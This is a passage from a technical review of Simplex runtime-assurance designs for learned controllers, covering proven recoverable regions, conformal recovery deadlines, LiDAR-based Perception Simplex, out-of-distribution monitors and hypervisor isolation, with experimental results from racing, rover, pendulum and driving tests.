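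Phan and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The fallback turns off the pump, because no controller can take back insulin it has already delivered. They deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none of 1,000 afterward. By the testing formula given earlier, 1,000 runs without such a dose support a failure rate below about 0.5% with 99% confidence, but only for patients who behave like the simulated ones.

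### Recoverable regions that grow

A monitor can also avoid unneeded switches by learning more about its fallback. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small proven region and enlarge it when the learned controller proposes a command that would leave it. The monitor forms a box by adding a margin around the state that the command would lead to, then calculates where the fallback would go from every state in the box. If no path touches an unsafe state, and all the paths either return to the proven region or settle into a new set that the fallback never leaves, the monitor adds these states to the region.

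If this fails, a repair program looks for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that brings the system back to the known region. It proves that the patch works and then adds it to the fallback. The paper's simplest example is a number that must stay between −3 and 8, with an initial proven region from −1 to 2. The learned controller proposes a move to 4, and the monitor proves that the fallback can return from there. At 6, the original fallback would keep increasing the number past the limit. The repair program finds that two "down" commands are enough to recover, and adds them to the fallback. A further repair extends the region to 8.

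Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on simulated laps of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Over 7.5 laps without an initial region, boxes of size 0.25 led to 2,945 extensions and 123 uses of the fallback. Boxes of size 1.0 led to fewer extensions (803) but more uses of the fallback (268), because larger boxes are harder to prove safe.

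Each extension took less than a second on a desktop computer, and an ordinary switching check took about 10 ms. If a proof isn't ready in time, the monitor can switch to the fallback and use the result on a later visit. Repair was much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

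The proofs apply to any learned controller, but the racing tests used a conventional path-following program instead of a learned one. The simulated car could also change speed instantly, so the results show little about how the method would handle a real car's dynamics.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the computationally demanding proofs beforehand. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and how well a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They compute a separate recoverable region for each fallback and each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor selects the curvatures the robot may meet during a recovery and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all of them. This set is usually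 larger than the set of states recoverable for every possible curvature.

The monitor accepts the learned controller's command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. If several could, the monitor stores the one with the shortest guaranteed recovery time. During a recovery, the monitor can switch to a faster fallback once the robot enters that fallback's region.

The robot had two fallbacks, one designed for 1.0 m/s with a larger region and one for 1.5 m/s with a faster recovery. In simulations that matched the model used for the proofs, the robot stayed within 1 m of the path in every run, even when its steering was reversed for three seconds. The slower fallback alone took over at an average of 0.406 m from the path, and the faster one alone at 0.392 m. With both, the average rose to 0.439 m, so the learned controller could take the robot three to five centimetres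 farther from the path before a fallback took over.

The guarantee failed on the real robot when the monitor predicted only one 0.05 s step ahead, as the theory allows. Wheel slip and other effects missing from the model carried the robot far outside the limit. Looking further ahead made the monitor switch earlier. Jäger and colleagues measured these maximum distances from the path in tests on circular tracks:

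| Prediction | Slower fallback alone | Faster fallback alone | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a 0.50 s prediction, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 m, but with the fallbacks combined, it exceeded that limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only the 0.75 s prediction worked in every configuration. These longer predictions are margins chosen by experiment, and the original proof doesn't show that they are large enough.

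In the final test, a neural network trained on human driving controlled the robot, and the monitor used a 0.60 s prediction. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. Jäger and colleagues counted about one intervention per run, excluding those at the start and finish. The monitor was fast enough, taking 0.028 ms per decision on average and 4.13 ms at worst in the circular tests.

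### Deadlines for an adapting controller

Some learned controllers can adapt to a fault while the system runs. If a spacecraft's thruster loses half its power, for example, the spacecraft may wobble for a few seconds while the controller adapts. A latched fallback that takes over at the first wobble would prevent the controller from recovering. But if the monitor waits indefinitely, it will never intervene when the controller fails to adapt.

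A *conformal recovery deadline* sets the waiting time from earlier recoveries. Engineers simulate n faults from which the controller recovers, record the recovery times and sort them from shortest to longest. To allow a fraction α of successful recoveries to run late, they set the deadline at the k-th time in the list, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 recoveries and α = 0.05, k is 190, so the 190th time becomes the deadline. If the next recovery comes from the same process as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of meeting the deadline. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but strict deadlines need a lot of data. With α = 0.001, the engineers need at least 999 recoveries.

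This promise, called *coverage*, limits how often the monitor interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded. It doesn't guarantee that waiting is safe. The system therefore also needs a hard limit, such as the edge of the recoverable region, at which the fallback takes over even if the deadline hasn't passed. This limit has to account for the fault, since a weak thruster may also make the fallback less effective. If the system often reaches the hard limit before the deadline, more than 5% of recoveries may be interrupted.

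Coverage is also an average over all faults. If 90% of faults are mild and the rest are severe, the overall rate can be 95% when 99% of recoveries from mild faults meet the deadline but only 59% of recoveries from severe faults do.

The most restrictive assumption is *exchangeability*, which means the order of the old and new cases carries no information. It fails if the thruster jams open and the calibration included only thrusters that lost power. Engineers can sometimes reweight the old cases if they know how the mix of faults has changed. If the new faults differ in unknown ways, the 95% figure no longer applies, and the deadline may be much too short or too long.

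The same problem affects other conformal safeguards. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for time series. In its obstacle-avoidance experiments, coverage reached the intended level only after about 1,000 samples, or 10 s of data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) bounds how often prediction errors exceed an allowed size, but the bound requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration set. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) gives a controller a fixed budget for recovery, then estimates a cautious lower bound on its performance. If that bound is too low for the task, a fallback takes over. Its guarantee depends on a well-calibrated predictive model.

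Engineers who know enough about the system can instead calculate a deadline from equations. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), an adaptive controller started outside the safe set and returned in 0.528 s, within the calculated limit of 2.324 s. A simpler controller that did not account for its uncertainty entered the safe set after 0.707 s but soon left again. A monitor that stopped timing at the first crossing would have wrongly recorded this as a recovery.

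### Learned switching rules

Damare and colleagues derive their switching rule from a barrier certificate, but this is difficult when the system has many variables. A neural network can instead learn to estimate each state's *safety value*, which is how well a safe policy could avoid failure from there. The monitor switches when the predicted value falls too low. But if the network overestimates the value of a dangerous state, the monitor may switch too late.

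Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the switching threshold as errors appear. The general idea is to add a safety margin q to each prediction, widen it after a miss and narrow it slightly after each success. A simple version is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, one miss widens the margin by as much as 19 successes narrow it. If the margin stays within fixed limits, the long-run share of misses must approach 5%.

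Huriot and colleagues prove a long-run guarantee of this kind for their method, but it doesn't cover every step. At ten decisions a second, a 5% error rate means an average of one miss every two seconds, and several could occur close together at a dangerous moment. A miss doesn't always cause an accident, because the fallback may still recover. But the theorem is about the network's estimate of safety, which can be wrong.

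*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes larger corrections after more serious errors. This should shorten runs of violations, though its bounds are also long-run averages. Formal checking gives a stronger guarantee when feasible. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks learned certificates at run time, and warns that a safeguard built on an unverified certificate has no guarantee of correctness.

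### Training under a safeguard

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may act dangerously in the process. A safeguard can block dangerous actions, but the agent may then not learn that they were bad. If the monitor replaces every dangerous command with the same safe one, reckless and careful proposals produce the same result, and the agent has no reason to prefer the careful ones unless the reward distinguishes them.

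Phan and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms. In one method, the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable command from the agent, and the agent learned from the replacement. In the other, the agent received a penalty for its own unrecoverable command, and the run ended safely. After a million training steps, they removed the fallback and tested the agents from 1,000 starting points.

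Agents trained on the replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Replacing bad commands with random safe ones also led to failure in every run. Agents trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The methods also differed in whether training runs continued after a bad command, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

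*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several safeguards and learning algorithms, and warned that training with a safeguard always risks making the agent depend on it. Simplex designs with a precomputed region interfered least with learning. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour benefited more from a safeguard than those that reuse older data. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) combines a filter with a penalty based on how much the filter changes the agent's command, so that the agent can learn to need fewer corrections.

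*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a suitable filter can reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. The filter must prevent every violation and otherwise restrict the agent as little as possible. This theorem is consistent with the earlier results because it applies to the agent and the filter together, so the agent may still propose dangerous commands that the filter always corrects. Developers can check whether an agent depends on its safeguard by running it alone in a simulator and counting the commands the monitor would have rejected, as Phan and colleagues did with the rover.

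## Errors in what the system perceives

The monitors described so far check a state supplied by perception software. If a car's learned detector misses a person carrying a mattress, the state contains no obstacle, and the monitor approves every command because an empty road is well inside the recoverable region. The car can then hit the person at full speed even though the Simplex design works as proven.

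A safety margin works only if the perception error has a known limit. If the distance estimates are never more than 2 m too long, the monitor can subtract 2 m from each one and the safety proof still holds. A missed obstacle has no such limit, since the software may report a clear road when an obstacle is 30 m away.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 for which US investigators had published reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, it repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The review describes how the systems responded, not necessarily what caused the crashes.

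### A second detector that engineers can analyse

Perception Simplex runs a simple obstacle detector alongside the learned one. The simple detector uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a hand-written geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. Its task is easier than the learned detector's because a car needs to know an obstacle's location, but not its type, to avoid hitting it. The detector needs a strict limit only on how much it overestimates distance, since an underestimate just makes the car brake early. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already found.

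The LiDAR on the car's roof sends out beams at fixed angles, and the lowest beams hit the road closest to the car. For each pair of neighbouring points in a vertical column, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line joining them. The slope is 0° between two points on a flat road and 90° between two points on the back of a truck. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm marks an obstacle.

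Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, proved when this works. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The line from the last road point to the first obstacle point has slope α, and the line between the two obstacle points has slope 90°. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. One of these changes must be at least 45°, so any threshold below 45° catches the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on whether α exceeds the threshold.

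Distant obstacles have to be taller because the beams spread out. Two beams 0.2° apart are about 9 cm apart at 25 m and 26 cm apart at 75 m. The exact minimum height rises and falls as different beams reach the obstacle, so Bansal and colleagues fitted a straight line above it. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For the roof sensor in Waymo's public driving dataset, the exact minimum height was below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

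The proof has three main conditions:

- Every beam must return from the first solid object it meets. Fog, smoke and rain can prevent this, as can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof sensor can't meet this condition within 6.7 m of the car, so lower sensors have to cover that area.

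Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the roof sensor and posed a risk of collision. An automatic check counted 7,402 of these as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes. This supports the proof, but many of the 7,565 cases are the same objects in successive frames, so the evidence is much weaker than 7,565 independent tests would be.

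### From detection range to a speed limit

If the detector is certain to find an obstacle at a known distance, engineers can calculate how fast the car may go. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, L the longest computing delay and a the braking deceleration. The car travels vL metres before it brakes and v²/(2a) metres while braking. Setting the total equal to D gives a maximum safe speed of

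v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s², with a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle 0.75 m high. The speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. These figures imply that D is only about 21 m, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 m. The gaps between the beams therefore set the speed limit, and a denser sensor would raise it. With this sensor, the car from the earlier sections, which brakes at 6 m/s² and has a 0.1 s cycle, would be limited to 15.3 m/s, so the guarantee would not cover its approach at 20 m/s.

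Bad weather lowers the speed limit further. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts LiDAR range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated sensor's range would be 10 m and the limit would fall to 12.1 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 m, but the nearest point where a beam meets the road is 3.9 m away, so there would be no guarantee.

While the car drives, the safety layer repeats four steps:

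1. It collects the learned detector's list of objects and the LiDAR detector's list of obstacles.
2. For each LiDAR obstacle, it checks whether the learned detector's list covers the same part of the road.
3. If not, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
4. If they could, it brakes the car fully.

The simulated tests of Perception Simplex used Baidu's Apollo driving software as the learned layer. The car started 10 to 100 m from an obstacle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, and the experimenters deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output. They compared the results with an ideal case in which the car braked immediately. Below 17.71 m/s, the worst outcome at each speed and distance was the same in both cases, but above that speed Perception Simplex had more collisions.

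The calculated speed limit was slightly too high because it assumed a delay of 10 ms. The longest measured times were 38 ms for LiDAR detection and 10 ms for the checks that follow. Using the total of 48 ms lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

Perception Simplex covers only failures to detect obstacles. It doesn't read traffic lights or classify objects. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping into the road. The safety layer brakes if the learned detector misses the deer, but it does nothing if the detector finds the deer and the planner decides to hit it, since hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into another vehicle. The guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. A plank on the road may be too low to detect, and a LiDAR fault could affect both the learned detector and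 the safety layer's detector.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then groups points and filters out noise, and an error there could still remove a real obstacle. The geometric detector also produces false alarms, and because the only response is to brake, a false alarm can end the journey even when the car could have driven around the supposed obstacle.

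*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis, with a simpler and more pessimistic rule that counts an obstacle as detectable only if it returns two consecutive LiDAR points.

### Letting the learned layer try again

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues try to reduce needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. When the learned layer proposes an unsafe command, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the command violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The learned layer then proposes a new command, and if that also fails the check, the fallback acts.

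Their Theorem 1 states that the chosen command always satisfies the safety constraints. It needs three assumptions:

- The checker never approves a command that violates the constraints.
- The fallback has a recoverable region, and the system starts in it.
- The safety layer operates within the conditions for which engineers verified it.

The proof covers the three commands the system could choose. The original or revised proposal is chosen only if it passes the check, so it is safe by the first assumption. The fallback's command is safe by the second assumption. The result therefore holds even if the learned layer ignores or misinterprets the feedback.

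However, the theorem covers only one decision. For lasting safety, the constraints must also require the next state to be recoverable, as in an ordinary Simplex monitor.

### Using a learned output in the safety layer

Perception Simplex may brake for a car parked in the next lane because its LiDAR detector has no information about where the lanes are. A learned lane detector could supply it, but safety standards normally prohibit a verified layer from depending on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this dependence can be acceptable if the learned detector's output is independent of the function the safety layer protects.

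They draw the driving software as a graph in which arrows show how information and faults can pass from one function to another. The graph has no loops, and all its paths end at one final planning or control function. They then classify each learned function by its relation to the learned obstacle detector:

- An *independent* function has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. They put lane detection in this group and allow the safety layer to use it.
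- An *upstream* function feeds the obstacle detector. Image preprocessing is an example. The safety layer may not use it, because one fault could then disable both the learned detector and its safeguard.
- A *downstream* function receives the obstacle detector's output, as a planner does. Using it would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover, so they exclude it too.

With lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. The formal guarantee is that an obstacle detector failure can't cause an unsafe action if the lane detector is correct. Perception Simplex gives the same guarantee.

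The two designs differ when both detectors are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane error disables the safety layer's response. The middle column gives the paper's formulas, and the last column uses the illustrative values f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

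| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both detectors are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.82 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.46 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃. If a lane error always makes the safety layer ignore the obstacle, Synergistic Simplex is no better in this case than the learned layer alone. They reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a car needs correct lanes anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison with brakes is weak, because engineers can test and certify brakes by established methods, but the lane detector is an unverified learned component.

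### Whether lane detection is really independent

The paper's definition of independence concerns the arrows between the two detectors, so it allows both to depend on the same camera, early network layers and training data. A dirty lens could then make the car miss an obstacle and misplace the lane markings at once. The theorem would still be true, since it covers only cases where the car places the lanes correctly, but those cases would make up a smaller share of the obstacle detector's failures.

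If an obstacle detector and a lane detector are each wrong in 1% of frames and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of frames. If half of the missed obstacles coincide with a lane error, both are wrong in 0.5% of frames, fifty times as often.

Shared parts are common in driving software. According to the survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), many systems detect objects, drivable areas and lanes with one shared network to save computation, and several early ones used the same dataset for all three tasks. The learned layer in the Synergistic Simplex tests was TransFuser++, a single model trained end to end and developed in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023). It produces its object detections and lane estimates from the same camera and LiDAR data.

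Sensor faults can also affect both object detection and road mapping. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applied 16 kinds of sensor corruption to six detection methods and four mapping methods. Both groups were highly susceptible, especially when the corruption affected two sensors at once. The benchmark used different models for the two tasks, so it doesn't measure how often one car would fail at both.

Outputs from a shared network don't always fail together. Jaeger and colleagues found a night-time case in which TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, planned a path into the opposing lane while its map of the road remained fairly accurate. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studied images deliberately altered to make a model err. An attack on either object detection or segmentation, which labels each part of an image, left the other task relatively unaffected,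 but an attack designed for both substantially degraded both.

Lane detection's place in the graph is therefore not enough to show that it is independent. Developers would need to measure how often lane errors and missed obstacles coincide, including in bad weather and with damaged sensors. Bansal and colleagues didn't measure this for TransFuser++, and their tests assumed that lane detection was correct.

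### How Synergistic Simplex performed

The main tests used the CARLA driving simulator, set to clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, the experimenters recorded the learned layer's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes, next lane |
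|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

The car never hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane under any of the designs. Lane information prevented most of the needless stops in that case, but it couldn't help when the obstacle blocked the car's own lane, because the safety layer could only brake.

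TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested that feedback feature with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) with an obstacle in its lane. They didn't report the planner's completion rate without the feedback, so the result doesn't show how much the feedback helped. They also didn't test both features in one car.

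### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Developers often have no simple detector that can check a learned component's output, but they can use a monitor that estimates whether the component is likely to be wrong. An *out-of-distribution monitor* scores how much each input differs from the training data. An *uncertainty monitor* estimates how sure the network is of its answer, for example by measuring how much several similar networks disagree. When the monitor's score passes a threshold, the system can slow down or hand over to a fallback.

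The threshold trades off the *detection rate*, the share of dangerous inputs the monitor flags, against the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless inputs it flags. A stricter threshold usually raises both.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one in 10,000 frames from a car's camera shows a hazard, and a monitor catches 95% of those frames with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million frames, it flags 95 that show a hazard and 9,999 that don't, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. To reduce false alarms, the monitor could wait for three flagged frames in a row, but a car moving at 20 m/s would travel another 4 m during the extra 0.2 s.

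Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on ordinary driving. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the car meets. A monitor that catches 95% of test images with fog or snow may still give the person with the mattress a normal score. A network can also be wrong about familiar inputs, or wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar ones, so there is no proof that such a monitor will catch its errors. The LiDAR bound covers every obstacle that meets its geometric conditions, whereas a measured detection rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. The failures a monitor misses also limit how much it can improve the reliability of the whole system.

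Some monitors compare the outputs of models that perform different tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* scores how well the objects found by a detector match the regions found by a segmentation model. Even when an attack degraded both models, their outputs disagreed enough for the monitor to distinguish attacked images from clean ones easily. Stronger alterations produced lower consistency scores. But the joint attack aimed only to increase the models' errors, and an attacker who also made the wrong outputs agree might be harder to detect. The monitor also can't flag an obstacle that both models miss if their outputs otherwise agree.

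### The runway-centreline tracker

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller then steers it. The work, carried out at NASA's Ames Research Center, used a flight simulator.

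They looked for conditions in which the system failed. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so they used a statistical model to choose tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 am, and it performed worse earlier in the morning, when the images were darker. In the afternoon, the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the tracker effectively stopped working.

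Dirt on the lens also caused failures. One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. A second was less sensitive to dirt but performed worse overall. He and Schumann therefore had the monitor switch from the first network to the second when it found dirt in a critical area. If neither network was suitable, an assured fallback took over.

The monitor turns these findings into rules, including:

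- The aircraft may use the tracker only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.
- The network must operate within the range of positions covered by its training data.
- The camera image must not be too dark, bright or blurred.
- The network's estimates must not jump suddenly or stay frozen for long.
- The aircraft must not be near the right edge of the runway and still pointing right for more than 10 s, with a matching rule for the left.

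The monitor ignores short, infrequent violations because reacting to every one would cause too many false alarms. He and Schumann report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many failures this tolerance lets through. Such rules can also be approximate. He and Schumann found that performance drops after 2 pm, but the time limit is 2:30 pm.

Several of the monitor's rules depend on the network's own estimates. If the network reports a small, slowly changing error while the aircraft drifts towards the runway's edge, the rule about pointing off the runway won't detect the drift. The monitor also uses navigation data such as GPS, but He and Schumann don't treat those measurements as verified. Its other rules mostly cover problems they had found or anticipated, such as shadows, fog and dirt. If fresh snow hid the centreline in a bright, sharp image at 11 am, the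 image would still satisfy the rules on time of day and image quality.

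## Keeping the safeguard separate: timing faults and attacks

Bad sensor data can cause a properly working monitor to give wrong results. If the monitor shares a computer with the learned component, that component can also stop the monitor from working.

The safety proof for the braking car assumes that the monitor runs every 0.1 s. Suppose it shares a processor with the network, and a slow computation delays the next check until 0.5 s after the last. The monitor has just let through a command for full acceleration, with the obstacle slightly more than 36.4 m away. By the next check, the car is travelling at 21.5 m/s with 26 m left. The fallback brakes fully, but the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even though neither the monitor nor the fallback contains a mistake.

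A controller may be provably stable at its assumed sampling rate, but an overrunning task in the operating system can silently add enough delay to break that assumption (Bulusu, 2025, *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*). The original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017), so its guarantee depends on the monitor and fallback executing correctly.

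A *safety case* is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a Simplex safety case must examine the resources the two sides share, because dividing a design into separate parts does not make the parts independent.

| Shared resource | How it can disable the safeguard | Possible separation |
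|---|---|---|
| Processor | The network's computation delays the monitor | Separate cores or computers |
| Memory, caches and memory bus | The learned side overwrites the fallback's data or slows its access | Partitioned memory and caches, reserved bandwidth |
| Operating system | A crash or takeover affects every program running under it | A separate operating system for each side |
| Sensors | A false reading misleads both sides | Additional sensors that fail differently |
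| Power | One failure shuts down both sides | Separate supplies |
| Network and motor connections | The learned side blocks the fallback's commands or sends its own | Only the safe side can reach the motors |

### Two domains on one chip

Early Simplex systems ran the monitor and both controllers as ordinary programs, so engineers also had to trust the operating system. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version that moved the monitor and fallback controller to a separate chip. However, the extra hardware adds size, weight and power consumption, which can be a problem for small robots and drones.

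Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put the neural network and its safeguard on one chip and separated them with a *hypervisor*, a small layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The *rich domain* runs Linux and the neural network. The *safe domain* runs the monitor and fallback, reads the sensors needed for safety and drives the motors. The hypervisor, called CLARE, gives each domain its own processor cores and memory. It can also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, so heavy computation in one domain interferes less with the other.

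They first used this design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a rotating horizontal arm. The controller has to turn the arm so that the rod stays upright. A command takes this path every 4 ms:

1. The safe domain measures the angles of the arm and rod, calculates the state and sends it to the rich domain.
2. A Linux program runs the network on that state and writes a motor command to a return port, which holds only the latest message.
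3. The safe domain calculates the fallback's command and reads the network's command from the port.
4. The safe domain sends one of the two commands to the motor, according to the monitor's decision.

The monitor runs every 2 ms, at a higher priority than any other task in the safe domain. It checks whether the pendulum is still recoverable and whether the return port contains a fresh message. If the network misses its deadline or Linux crashes, no fresh message arrives, and the monitor can switch to the fallback, whose command is ready. The message check doesn't catch a wrong command that arrives on time, so the monitor also has to check the pendulum's state.

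### The pendulum experiment

The monitor calculates xᵀPx, the quantity that defines the Lyapunov ellipsoid described earlier. It switches to the fallback when this value reaches 1 and returns control to the network once the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

Nesti and colleagues trained a small network in simulation, let it balance the real pendulum, and then pushed the pendulum. The network drove the pendulum towards instability, so the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back until the network could resume.

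They also timed 10,000 cycles. Each of the safe domain's steps took less than 4 µs, but the full exchange with the network took between 289 and 3,976 µs, so the slowest met the 4,000 µs deadline by only 24 µs. By the testing formula given earlier, 10,000 independent exchanges without a miss support a miss rate below about 0.05% with 99% confidence. At 250 exchanges a second, that could still mean a miss about every nine seconds. The check for fresh messages is therefore important, but Nesti and colleagues report no test that deliberately made the network miss its deadline.

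The monitor also checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because the timing was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. No bad command took the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments, and the fallback recovered from every state they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The timing argument is weak, though, because calculating xᵀPx took less than 0.4 µs and a linear one-step prediction needs about as much arithmetic.

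### The rover experiments

The other test system was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 2 m wide. Its LiDAR was connected to the safe domain, which reduced the data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45° to either side. The network used these distances to choose a speed and turning rate. Each cycle lasted 100 ms, the time between LiDAR scans.

The monitor used three safety zones instead of a calculated recoverable region. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle entered the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one entered the middle zone. If an obstacle entered the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a human operator allowed it to continue. Nesti and colleagues set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

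| Test | What the experimenters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | Commanded a constant speed near the rover's 3 m/s maximum towards an obstacle | The speed limits tightened and the rover stopped in time |
| Sudden obstacle | Threw a cardboard box in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle |
| Simulated attack | Doubled the network's output through the rich domain's internet connection | The monitor limited the speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop |

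The last test shows that the safe domain can limit excessive commands, but it is weak evidence that the two domains are isolated. The simulated attacker used a control the experimenters had built into the rich domain, and didn't try to break out of that domain or exhaust the resources the two domains share. Nesti and colleagues accept that this may not count as a proper cyberattack.

Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor. They argued that this was safe because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still completed the reported run, but a safeguard against a compromised network shouldn't rely on the network's own speed limit.

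The rover's safe domain also ran Linux, partly because Linux supports the necessary sensor drivers. Nesti and colleagues removed its internet access and unnecessary services, but it was still much more complex than the small real-time system they used for the pendulum. In both the rover and the pendulum, the two domains shared a hypervisor, chip and power supply, so a fault in any of these could disable both domains. Three of the paper's seven authors hold shares in the company that makes CLARE.

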